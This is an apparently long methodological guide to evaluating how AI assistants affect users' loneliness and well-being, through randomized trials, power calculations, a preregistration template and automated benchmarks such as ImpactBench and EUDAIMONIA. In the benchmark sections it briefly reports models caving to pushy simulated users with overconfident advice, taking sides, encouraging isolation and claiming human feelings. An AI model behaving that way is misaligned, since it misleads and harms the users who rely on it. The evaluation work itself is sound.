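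A trial that compares using an assistant with not using one also has to specify what the comparison group does instead. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Both activities involve text and a screen, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of companionship. The researchers found no overall effect on social health. A chatbot can compare less well with a more beneficial alternative. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 experiment in which 296 new university students spent two weeks chatting with a supportive chatbot, chatting with another person or writing a short journal entry. The chatbot did not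 bring the benefits that the human partner did. A chatbot could therefore be no worse for people than word games and still leave them worse off if it replaces time they would have spent texting someone.

Most people who would join such a study already use an assistant, which makes it hard to study the effect of starting. Zhao and colleagues therefore took assistants away from existing users. But the effect of stopping isn't simply the reverse of the effect of starting, because someone who stops may miss the assistant for a while or keep habits formed while using it.

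### One assistant per person, or both

In a between-person design, each participant uses one assistant. In a crossover design, each participant uses both in random order and serves as their own comparison. A crossover design needs far fewer people. If a person's scores with the two assistants correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of d = 0.2 takes about 196 people in total, compared with 784 in a between-person design.

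That saving depends on the first assistant having no lasting effect on the participant. People in the month-long steering trials grew more attached to their assistants, and someone who has just lost a warm one may judge the next unusually harshly. Advice also carries over. Once the first assistant has told Hanna that her friend is to blame for a quarrel, she can't discuss it with a second assistant as if she hadn't heard that.

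A crossover design suits ratings of single answers or short conversations on separate topics. For well-being, dependence or skill, where effects are expected to last, each person should use only one assistant. An evaluator who has already run a crossover trial and suspects carry-over can analyse the first period alone, but this loses most of the precision.

### Brands, versions and memory

The experiment with "American" and "Chinese" chatbots found that a label can change trust before the assistant has written anything. Both assistants should therefore appear in the same interface under neutral names and be instructed not to reveal who made them. At the end, the evaluator can ask participants which product they think they used, and if most guess correctly, the blinding failed.

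The speed of an assistant's replies can reveal which assistant it is, or sway a rating on its own. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study run by the research recruitment company Prolific in which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 language models, two at a time, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The replies appeared side by side as the models produced them, so participants could see which was faster. That is reasonable when comparing products, but when comparing advice it would be better to delay the faster replies.

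Hiding the brand removes any effect the name has on users. People outside a study know which assistant they are using, and a famous name may make them check its answers less. A developer who wants to measure the effect of the product as sold can add a smaller group that sees the real name.

Models also change while a study is running. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users between September 2024 and May 2026 and couldn't find out whether the company had altered its models or moderation in that time. Even a change of one version can matter. VentureBeat reported that in a later round of HUMAINE, Gemini 3 Pro came first on trust, ethics and safety 69% of the time across demographic groups, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures depend partly on the rival models and are not the percentage of people who trusted each model. A trial that reports only "Gemini", without the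 version, would be nearly impossible to interpret.

The evaluator should use a dated version of each assistant that the provider has promised to keep available, and record its instructions, settings, tools and safety filters. Sending each assistant the same prompts every week may reveal unannounced changes. Recruiting for both groups at the same pace also helps, because an unavoidable update then reaches similar numbers of people at the same stage in each group.

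Both assistants should start with no memory of the user, or with the same summary of the user. If existing users of A keep three years of remembered conversations while new users of B start with none, a difference in results may come from that history rather than from the assistants themselves. In a long trial of products that have memory, it should normally stay on, since its effects may take weeks to build up.

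### Choosing what people talk about

Participants in HUMAINE chose their own topics. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and 10.5% asked for personal advice. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversation topics collected. Letting participants choose gives a realistic picture of ordinary use, but only a very large study will include enough conversations about quarrels and loneliness to learn much from them.

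An evaluator interested in personal advice should assign some of the tasks rather than let participants choose them all. Each participant can describe a current problem of their own before learning which assistant they will get, because people who choose a problem after using a warm assistant may choose a more intimate one. They can later discuss both that problem and a standard written one with the assistant. The standard problem makes answers comparable, and the evaluator can follow up on the consequences of the real one.

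HUMAINE sent every message to both models at once, so that both responded to the same user. Petrova and colleagues chose this design because separate conversations would soon have diverged. But a relational evaluation needs to observe that divergence. Suppose A asks Hanna how her friend would describe the cancellation, and B simply agrees with her. In the shared design, B also receives her answer to A's question and may write a better second reply because of it. Evaluators who want to compare whole conversations therefore need to run a separate one with each assistant, though the shared design is suitable for comparing answers.

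### What the MIT and OpenAI trial can show

In their first report, published in March 2025, Fang and colleagues described differences between the conditions. For example, voice chatbots seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. The time people spent with the chatbot differed between conditions, and the researchers adjusted for it. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), instead reports no significant effects of the conditions, and worse outcomes among people who voluntarily used the chatbot more, regardless of condition.

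Adjusting for time spent with each chatbot can bias the comparison, even though it seems to compare people who had the same amount of each. Time spent comes after random assignment, and the chatbot can influence it. In an invented example, half of each group happens to have a lonely month, for reasons unrelated to the study. Lonely people talk to the chatbot for longer, and everyone talks for longer when they can use their voice. The chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

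| | Ordinary month | Lonely month | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day with text | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Minutes a day with voice | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Loneliness at the end, with either | 40 | 60 | 50 |

Comparing the whole groups correctly shows no difference, since both average 50. But among people who talked for ten minutes a day, the text users had a lonely month and score 60, while the voice users had an ordinary month and score 40. In this subgroup, voice appears to lower loneliness by 20 points. A regression that adjusts for minutes has the same error, and a questionnaire from before the study can't correct it, because the lonely month had not yet begun.

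Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If voice harms people by keeping them talking when they would otherwise see friends, comparing people with equal talking time removes that harm from the result. The main analysis should therefore be an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone by the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they then did.

Exclusions can cause the same problem. Of the 2,539 people enrolled in the trial, 981 remained in the analysis after exclusions based on behaviour during the trial. If lonely people got bored with one version of the chatbot and quit, the remaining users of that version would appear less lonely.

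Two analyses in the first report also disagreed. A model that followed each person over the weeks found no significant effects of the conditions, but an ordinary regression found some. The regression had 4,896 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated), consistent with five rows for each of the 981 people. If it treated a person's five rows as independent, its standard errors could have been too small by a factor of up to about 2.2. The revised abstract gives no reason for the change in results, so neither this possible error nor the adjustment for time is known to explain it.

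The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation. Using the chatbot more may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening. To find out what effect more time has, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people use the chatbot, for instance by capping one group at five minutes a day and asking another to use it for thirty.

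### Taking assistants away, or following users for a year

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned participants to give up AI for either fourteen days or one. They had the comparison group stop for a day, rather than not at all, because they hoped this would reduce dropout and make the groups' expectations more alike. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully.

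The estimated fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations comes from comparing the groups as assigned, including people who broke the rules. If those people gained nothing, the effect on those who complied was about 0.12. Two weeks after the experiment, loneliness was still lower in the two-week group, by 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the other group, so the difference may be due to continued lighter use rather than a lasting effect of the break.

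People who complied for two weeks earned an extra $80, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The larger payment probably helps explain why fewer people in the two-week group dropped out, and being paid well to change a habit could affect how people describe the result. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the result may not hold for anyone who would have refused.

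The Character.AI survey could follow people for much longer because nobody had to give anything up. Zhang and colleagues found that 108 of the 439 people who returned after about a year had stopped using the chatbots altogether, which an experiment of a few weeks could not have shown. But people chose how much to use the service, so the survey can't separate the effect of using it from their reasons for using it.

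It also kept only 37% of its original sample. About 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. The people who came back had started with lower well-being and lighter use than those who did not. Comparing everyone in the first survey with everyone in the second could therefore show a fall in well-being even if no individual's well-being had changed.

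The researchers corrected for this by modelling each person's chance of returning and including it in the analysis. This kind of correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning, is a plausible candidate. No correction can account for differences that nobody measured, such as a break-up in month eight. The survey's main question about companionship also changed, from choosing one purpose to rating several, so changes in the answers are hard to interpret.

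| Study | What the design can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues, side-by-side ratings | Which model people prefer after a short conversation | Effects on their lives |
| Fang and colleagues, nine versions of a chatbot | Whether the versions differ over four weeks | Whether any version is better than no chatbot, or what heavier use does |
| Guingrich and Graziano, chatbot or word games | The effect of taking up a companion chatbot | Small effects, or effects on established users |
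| Zhao and colleagues, 14 days or one day without AI | The effect of a break on willing existing users | Which assistant or feature is responsible |
| Zhang and colleagues, two surveys a year apart | Who keeps using chatbots, and what goes with it | Whether using them causes lower well-being |

### How many people a trial needs

The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is as large as the evaluator assumes. With two equal groups and the conventional 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

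$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of $d$, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

Measuring the outcome before the trial as well as at the end reduces the required sample size $n$, because much of the variation in final scores was already present at the start. If the first and last scores correlate at $r$, including the first score in the analysis multiplies $n$ by $1 - r^2$.

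| True effect | No baseline | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 392 | 294 | 200 | 98 |
| d = 0.1 | 1,568 | 1,176 | 800 | 392 |
| d = 0.05 | 6,272 | 4,704 | 3,199 | 1,568 |

The last column is realistic for some outcomes. In the first report by Fang and colleagues, the regression explained about three quarters of the variation in final loneliness, mostly through the starting score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between the starting and final scores. Mood varies more from week to week, so its correlation will usually be lower. Subtracting the first score from the last uses the same data less efficiently. It multiplies $n$ by $2(1-r)$, which leaves the required sample unchanged when $r$ is 0.5 and increases it when $r$ is lower.

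These calculations help in interpreting null results. If the 981 people were evenly divided, each of the three modes had about 327 users, and the trial had 80% power to detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.11 standard deviations between two modes. It found no significant effects, so large differences are unlikely, but small ones remain possible. The trial by Guingrich and Graziano had about 91 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 standard deviations or larger without a baseline measure, or 0.21 with one as predictive as the one in the larger trial. Its null result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit or harm that would matter in a popular product.

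Zhao and colleagues chose their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one a third as large, which was barely detectable even with repeated measurement. Judging from the reported p value of 0.028, a repeat of the same experiment would reach significance only about 60% of the time if the true effect is 0.10. Significant results from trials with limited power also tend to be overestimates, because trials that overestimate the effect by chance are more likely to reach significance.

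A trial has to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. If a fifth of participants leave, a trial that needs 392 people per group at the end has to start with 490 per group. If it retained only 37%, as the Character.AI survey did, it would have to start with about 1,060.

Recruiting more people doesn't fix the bias from uneven dropout. In the deactivation experiment, the one-day group lost about 12 percentage points more of its members than the two-week group. If loneliness had fallen by half a standard deviation more in those extra people than in the rest of their group, their absence would create a false difference between the groups of about 0.07 standard deviations, most of the reported effect. The researchers reweighted their data to account for dropout and got similar estimates, which is reassuring, but reweighting can only correct for differences they measured. Paying both groups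 the same for the final survey would be a better safeguard.

People who don't use the assistant they received dilute the measured effect. If 20% of one group never open it, a true effect of 0.10 appears as 0.08, and the required sample grows by 56%.

Comparing many assistants also takes more people per assistant, because the significance threshold has to be stricter. Five assistants make ten pairs, and running ten tests at the 5% threshold makes at least one false alarm much more likely. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% here. At that threshold, detecting d = 0.2 takes about 666 people per assistant, or 3,330 in all, compared with 784 for a single pair. Comparing each of four newcomers only with the current assistant requires four tests and reduces the total to about 2,790. It is usually better to use cheaper tests first to choose two or three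 serious candidates.

### When people can't choose, or choose differently

In HUMAINE, participants compared pairs of models on four qualities and named an overall winner, and they could choose a tie for any of these judgments. Only 10% of the overall judgments were ties, but 65% of those on "trust, ethics and safety" were. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similar on this quality, or that ordinary conversations rarely reveal the difference. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because a person who asks two models for a pasta recipe learns almost nothing about which of them would mislead her about a lump in her neck.

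Ties also reduce the number of usable judgments. Detecting that 55% of people with a preference favour A takes about 784 judgments that name a winner, which requires 871 comparisons if 10% are ties and 2,240 if 65% are. HUMAINE collected about 24,000 comparisons across 378 possible pairs, an average of about 63 per pair, of which only about 22 would name a winner on trust. Its statistical model compensates by using each assistant's results against all the others, but the trust ranking still rests on much less evidence than the overall ranking.

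More raters would narrow the uncertainty but wouldn't improve the question, which covers reliability, transparency, ethics and safety together. A tie could mean either "equally trustworthy" or "I can't tell", so an evaluator should offer those answers separately. The evaluator should also set tasks in which trust matters and plant errors of known seriousness in them, as in the reliance experiments. People's behaviour would then provide evidence about trust that their ratings can't.

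The overall rankings varied more with participants' age than with their politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in an age group differed from its rank among all participants by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Some of this variation is noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in score can move a model several places. But noise alone does not obviously explain why age mattered twice as much as ethnicity. The models are now old, so the ranking has little practical use, but the disagreement between age groups still suggests that results from young volunteers may not hold for older people.

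A trial should recruit people who resemble the product's users, or weight the results to match them. Testing whether an effect differs between groups takes much more data than testing the effect itself. If 784 people are enough to detect an average difference of 0.2, about 3,136 are needed to detect that the difference is 0.2 larger in one half of the sample than in the other. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that badly designed subgroup analyses can give unreliable results. A fair compromise is to name two or three subgroups in advance and treat any others as ideas for the next study.

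### Novelty and guessing the purpose

People may find a new assistant exciting at first, or irritating because it differs from the old one. In the steering trials, the warm versions lost more than half of their lead in engagement over a month. Evaluators should therefore measure repeatedly and name a late measurement as the main one. If the participants already use A and half of them are moved to B, only that half has to adjust to a change. Giving everyone a new interface, including those who stay with A, makes the disruption more equal.

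The result may also depend on how long people have used AI. In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had had ChatGPT accounts longer, so a trial with newcomers might have shown a smaller drop.

Participants often guess what a study is about, and some then give the answers they think the researchers want. This is hardest to avoid when one group gives up AI, since participants know which group they are in. The invitation can describe "a study of digital tools and daily life" without mentioning loneliness, and the questionnaires can include sleep, work and news reading alongside the outcomes of interest. At the end, the evaluator should ask participants what they thought the study was testing and explain anything that was withheld. An effect that appears only among people who guessed the purpose is suspect, but this comparison isn't conclusive because the group people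 are assigned to can affect whether they guess.

Records of behaviour are useful because people can't skew them as easily as ratings. A time-stamped log of calls to friends, collected with consent, would be stronger evidence of socialising than the daily reports that Zhao and colleagues used.

### A preregistration template

A preregistration is a time-stamped plan that researchers file before they see the results. It stops them from trying several outcomes and analyses and reporting only the one that worked, and it lets readers see where the researchers departed from the plan. The two conflicting analyses in the first MIT and OpenAI report show why the plan should name one main statistical model.

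Researchers can change their planned analysis if they report the change. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis also used every survey in between. They disclosed this, also ran an analysis close to the original plan, and found a similar effect.

The example below is for a four-week trial testing whether assistant B makes people lonelier than assistant A. An evaluator can keep the headings and replace the entries.

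| Heading | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does four weeks with B, compared with A, change loneliness? |
| Participants | Adults who use an assistant at least weekly, with quotas for age and country that match the product's users |
| Assignment | One assistant per person, chosen at random by computer within bands of starting loneliness and previous AI use |
| Assistants | Exact versions, instructions, tools and filters; memory on, starting empty; fixed test prompts every Monday |
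| Disguise | Same interface, neutral names, equal reply speed; participants guess the product and the study's purpose at the end |
| Tasks | Three ten-minute conversations a week, one of them about a problem that the participant described before assignment; free use otherwise |
| Main outcome | UCLA Loneliness Scale at week 4, also measured before assignment |
| Smallest difference that matters | 0.1 standard deviations, also stated in points on the scale |
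| Main analysis | Everyone in the group they were assigned to, adjusting for starting loneliness, age and country; no adjustment for minutes, messages or anything else measured after assignment |
| Sample size | 800 per group at the end (80% power, baseline correlation of 0.7); 1,000 per group at the start, to allow for 20% dropout |
| Exclusions | Only for reasons known before assignment, such as a duplicate account |
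| Missing answers | Equal payment for the final survey in both groups; report dropout by group; repeat the analysis assuming that the people who left B did worse |
| Other outcomes | Well-being, emotional dependence and time with friends, with a correction for three tests |
| Subgroups | People under 35 against people over 55; the loneliest quarter at the start |
| Individual harm | Number in each group whose loneliness rises by more than the scale's reliable-change threshold |
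| Safety | Who reviews signs of a crisis, how quickly, and what would stop the trial |
| Decision | Release B only if the whole 95% interval for its effect on loneliness lies below an increase of 0.1 standard deviations |
| Changes to the plan | Date, reason, and whether anyone had seen results by group |

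## Scoring assistants with automated well-being benchmarks

The trial in that template needs about 2,000 people and four weeks, and a developer may have replaced one of the assistants before the trial ends. An automated benchmark, which needs no participants, gives several models the same test situations and uses a model judge to score their replies.

### From a value to a score

The MIT Media Lab and partners at several other universities published ImpactBench in October 2026. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and includes the example of a learner who asks an assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course.

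1. **Turn a value into observable behaviours.** Nobody can score "supports the user's agency" directly, but a reader can check whether the assistant invited the learner to weigh the options. ImpactBench calls each such behaviour a metric and labels it desirable or harmful. The researchers gathered criteria from 26 sources, including existing benchmarks and proposals from outside experts. A language model drafted the metrics and the researchers revised them, ending with 460 desirable behaviours and 349 harmful ones.
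2. **Write scenarios.** Another model wrote three situations for each metric and adapted each one for a teenager and an adult, which makes six. A scenario includes planned moves by the user. In the third turn, for example, the learner might stress that enrolment closes soon.
3. **Simulate or collect user messages.** Some benchmarks take messages from records of real conversations. In ImpactBench, Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user for up to six turns, with typing errors, and keeps pushing the assistant towards a failure.
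4. **Generate replies.** Ten models answer, mostly without the instructions, memory and safeguards of the finished products.
5. **Score the conversation.** GPT-5.6 Luna reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The researchers don't tell it whether the behaviour is desirable or harmful.
6. **Check the judge.** Experts read some of the same conversations and give their own verdicts.
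7. **Combine the scores.** A model passes if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided a harmful one, and the benchmark averages the passes.

The results depend heavily on the simulated user. Ten of the project's own experts rated 81% of sampled conversations as somewhat or very realistic, but 71% as putting significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* therefore warns that the scores do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

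### How uncertain a single metric is

A total of 48,540 conversations sounds like plenty, but 809 metrics and ten models share them, which leaves six for each metric and model. A model's score on one metric can therefore only be 0%, 17%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83% or 100%. If the model's true pass rate is $p$, the standard error over $n$ independent conversations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model has a true pass rate of 50%, its score on six conversations has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A model that passes four of the six scores 67%, with a 95% interval from roughly 30% to 90% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Even a model that passes all six could have a true pass rate as low as 61%. If one model passes five and another passes one, an exact test gives p = 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

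These calculations are optimistic. The teenage and adult versions of a scenario share a situation, so the six conversations contain less information than six unrelated ones. The researchers also ran each conversation only once, and the judge makes mistakes.

Some of the most quotable findings come from small samples. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that models offered manageable steps for users to try themselves 26.7 percentage points less often to teenagers than to adults. With ten models and three situations, each age group had 30 conversations on that metric, so the gap amounts to eight conversations. The researchers picked this result out from many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. Across all the metrics, models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with teenagers than with adults.

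An evaluator who cares about one behaviour needs many more conversations that test it. Distinguishing a model that passes 70% of the time from one that passes 60% takes about 350 independent conversations per model for 80% power. These conversations need to cover new situations, because repeating the same three would only give a more precise pass rate for those three.

### Results for desirable and undesirable behaviour

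Averages over many metrics are much more precise. Across all ten models, the pass rate was 68.7% for desirable behaviour (95% interval 66.2% to 71.0%) and 53.1% for harmful behaviour (50.4% to 55.6%). The intervals account for the choice of metrics, but not for variation from rerunning the simulated user or the judge.

| Area | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
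| Psychological | 68.8% | 44.6% |
| Physical | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Social | 68.4% | 55.7% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

All ten models did better at showing desirable behaviour than at avoiding harmful behaviour, but the scoring could produce much of this gap by itself. Suppose that any behaviour has a 15% chance of appearing in each reply, independently of the other replies. Over six replies, it has a 62% chance of appearing at least once. The model then passes 62% of the time if the behaviour is desirable and 38% of the time if it is harmful. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also caution that the two kinds of metric test different behaviours, so the gap does not establish that avoiding harm is harder than helping.

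Differences between models are more informative. Pass rates ranged from 59% to 75% for desirable behaviour but from 30% to 68% for harmful behaviour. On social relationships, where the harmful behaviours include taking sides and encouraging isolation, the range was 17% to 83%. Hanna's choice of assistant could matter a lot if she pressed it to agree that her friend was to blame.

Some failures develop over the course of a conversation. In one, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra about a job offer in another city. The assistant first gave a balanced way to compare the options, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down. When challenged, it admitted that it had been too certain. A benchmark that scored only the first or last reply would have missed the overconfident advice.

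All ten models failed every conversation on seven metrics for harmful behaviours that intrude on a user's planning. The models might share a weakness, or the definitions might be impossible to satisfy. The researchers say that these metrics need an audit. Until then, the metrics lower every model's average score without helping anyone choose between assistants.

### Weighting the scores

An overall score depends on how much weight each behaviour gets. ImpactBench's main results give every conversation equal weight, so a source that contributed more metrics has more influence. Two of the 26 sources, a Stanford list of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supply just over half of the harmful-behaviour metrics. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also calculated scores that give each source equal weight.

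| Model | Harm avoided, conversations weighted equally | Harm avoided, sources weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Luna and Sonnet swap places on harmful behaviour, while the order for desirable behaviour is the same under both methods. Weighting each source equally gives some conversations a large influence on the result. One source, Positive Alignment, has a single harmful-behaviour metric, so each of its six conversations moves a model's overall score by two thirds of a point. Luna passed three of the six, and two more passes would have put it back in second place.

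The weights express how much one harm matters compared with another, so no statistical method can choose them. An evaluator should set them before seeing the results, then check whether other reasonable weights would change the decision. Here, Terra's 2.1-point lead over Luna in avoiding harm held whichever source was removed. Removing either KORA or the Stanford list reversed Terra's 0.2-point lead in desirable behaviour, so the two models are effectively tied on that measure.

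An overall score can also hide the result an evaluator needs. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth of ten for desirable behaviour but first on the metrics for supporting creativity. ImpactBench's public summary, which resembles a nutrition label, gives Luna an overall B− for a score of 0.71 and Sonnet a C+ for 0.69. A parent comparing the two letter grades could easily overestimate the difference.

### Checking the judge against people

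The ranking also depends on Luna's verdicts. When Luna judged 240 conversations three times each, all three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases overall, but in only 75% for desirable behaviours. Taking the majority of several verdicts would remove some of this inconsistency, but not errors Luna makes every time.

The project's own experts accepted 80.5% of a sample of Luna's verdicts, rejected 6.9% and were unsure about the rest. They saw Luna's verdicts and reasons before judging, which may have swayed them. In a better test, 19 outside experts gave their own ratings, and Luna agreed with their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667.

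Kappa corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts had assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. ImpactBench's figures imply that $p_e$ was 0.5, which happens when either side uses two labels equally often. The calculation is $(0.833 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.667$, which means the judge achieved two thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

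The same agreement can be nearly worthless when one label is much more common. Suppose that the judge and the experts each mark a behaviour as absent in 90% of conversations. Chance agreement is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.833 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.07$$

In 1,000 conversations, the judge and the experts would each find the behaviour 100 times but agree on only about 17 cases. Random labelling at the same rate would produce about ten agreements. Some ImpactBench metrics measure even rarer behaviours, such as avoiding soliciting further conversation, which the models did in only 1.7% of cases. An evaluator therefore needs to know, for each important behaviour, what share of the experts' cases the judge found and what share of the judge's cases the experts confirmed.

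The 83.3% figure is uncertain. Only 36 conversations, on four metrics adapted from HumaneBench, had more than one outside reviewer. If the figure comes from those, it means 30 out of 36, with an interval from about 68% to 92%. The outside reviews also used an earlier set of models. On one metric, whether the assistant helps a learner build their own reasoning, pairs of experts gave the same rating only 44% of the time. That metric needs a clearer definition, because a judge can't match experts who disagree with each other.

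Judge errors also distort comparisons and measured rates. If the judge is wrong in one case in six, both when a behaviour is present and when it is absent, a true difference of 15 percentage points between two models will appear as 10. A harmful behaviour that occurs in 2% of conversations will appear to occur in 18%, and most of the flagged conversations will be false alarms.

Errors that favour one developer are worse, because they can create a difference where none exists. Luna judged its own replies and those of Terra, a model from the same developer, and the two came first and second. This could reflect favouritism, and repeating the test with the same judge can't rule that out. *EUDAIMONIA* provides a better check. Replacing its main judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with one from OpenAI or Google hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlations of at least 0.96).

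Human reviewers can also replace the judge altogether. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes a benchmark built from 1,576 real counselling conversations. Ten reviewers with clinical training scored the replies of five models and highlighted the words that justified each score. As the conversations went on, the models gave more directions and asked fewer open questions. This fits ImpactBench's low scores for agency. Because the two benchmarks use such different data and scoring, the pattern is unlikely to come only from simulated users or one faulty judge.

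### Real messages, written questions and simulated users

*EUDAIMONIA* tests a narrower idea of well-being than ImpactBench. Under its design code, assistants should be clear that they are not human, avoid manufacturing intimacy, and not prolong conversations for their own sake. The researchers turned these principles into nine requirements, such as not inventing personal experiences and not offering the assistant as a replacement for human company.

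The benchmark's 969 opening messages come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Of these, 322 are unchanged, and language models rewrote the other 647 to make a violation more likely. In one example on the *EUDAIMONIA* website, a user declares their love. Grok 4 replies that the user has a special place in its heart, while a Claude model replies that it is an AI and has no heart.

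The researchers chose messages that had already led older models to break the code. From about 561,000 casual conversations in English, their filters kept 1,047 candidates, or roughly one in 540. They checked each message only against the requirements it was likely to trigger, which gave 3,147 checks. A violation rate of 20% on these checks therefore doesn't mean 20% of ordinary replies break the code.

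Among 26 models, Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate, at 13.8%. GPT-6-Astra was second lowest at 19.2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 28.6%. Grok-3, which came 19 months before Grok-4.7, had a rate of 67.3%, so this behaviour can change quickly. But Grok-4.7 still failed 53% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI, which isn't apparent from its good overall score.

Because models may have seen the public messages in training, the researchers also keep 229 longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra again did best, with rates of 20.1% and 24.0%. In these tests, the model continues a real person's conversation with ChatGPT, so the person's next message responds to ChatGPT's reply rather than the tested model's. A simulated user can react to the tested model but may not react as a person would, so using both methods is better than relying on either alone.

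*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 standalone questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. By the paper's own breakdown, about 69% have a fixed answer, and many come from existing exams. The character questions, for instance, draw on a standard test of moral scenarios. A high score can therefore reflect knowledge as much as good advice.

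One benchmark scores replies to open questions with a model judge, which takes on the role of an expert, such as a financial adviser, and answers 25 yes-or-no questions about each reply. The judge also scores replies on other dimensions that seem relevant, so advice about retirement savings can earn a relationships score for mentioning the user's family. A reply scores zero if it is harmful, merely defers or doesn't answer. ImpactBench penalises assistants for making a medical diagnosis, so a reply that declines to diagnose a lump and sends the user to a doctor could pass on ImpactBench but score zero on the first benchmark.

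HumaneBench, from the organisation Building Humane Technology, tests models on eight principles, including respect for users' attention, according to the technology site Built In. Its distinctive feature is that it tests how models behave when instructed to disregard those principles. This is useful because companies write their own instructions for the models they build products on, so a model that behaves well by default may not do so in every product.

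| Benchmark | Construct | Data | Scoring | Latest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Psychological, physical and social effects | Simulated conversations of up to six turns | One judge, pass or fail on 809 metrics | Ten models, October 2026: 59% to 75% for desirable behaviour, 30% to 68% for avoiding harm |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Honesty about being an AI, intimacy and prolonged use | 969 real or rewritten opening messages, plus 229 secret conversations | One judge, checked against two others | 26 models, autumn 2026: lowest violation rate 13.8% |
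| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Seven dimensions of a good life | 1,229 single questions | Fixed answers, and a judge acting as various experts | 28 models, July 2025: highest score 72 out of 100 |
| HumaneBench | Eight principles of humane technology | Written scenarios under different instructions | Graded rubric, with human checks of the judge | Metrics adapted for ImpactBench, October 2026: 64% for desirable behaviour, 34% for avoiding harm |

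The percentages in the last column can't be compared across benchmarks, because each benchmark uses its own situations and a harder set of questions lowers every model's score.

### Faith and the account of a good life

The Flourishing AI Benchmark shows most clearly how a score depends on a view of what makes a life go well. Six of its dimensions come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He considers religious community a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education, but not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh dimension, partly because research by the Barna Group found that people with an active church connection tend to flourish more.

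That finding doesn't justify a separate dimension for faith. If churchgoing helps people flourish, it is a means to flourishing, as education is, and the benchmark doesn't give education its own dimension. The researchers' other reason, that many people regard faith as part of a good life in itself, is stronger, but it supports scoring an assistant on faith only when the assistant is advising those people.

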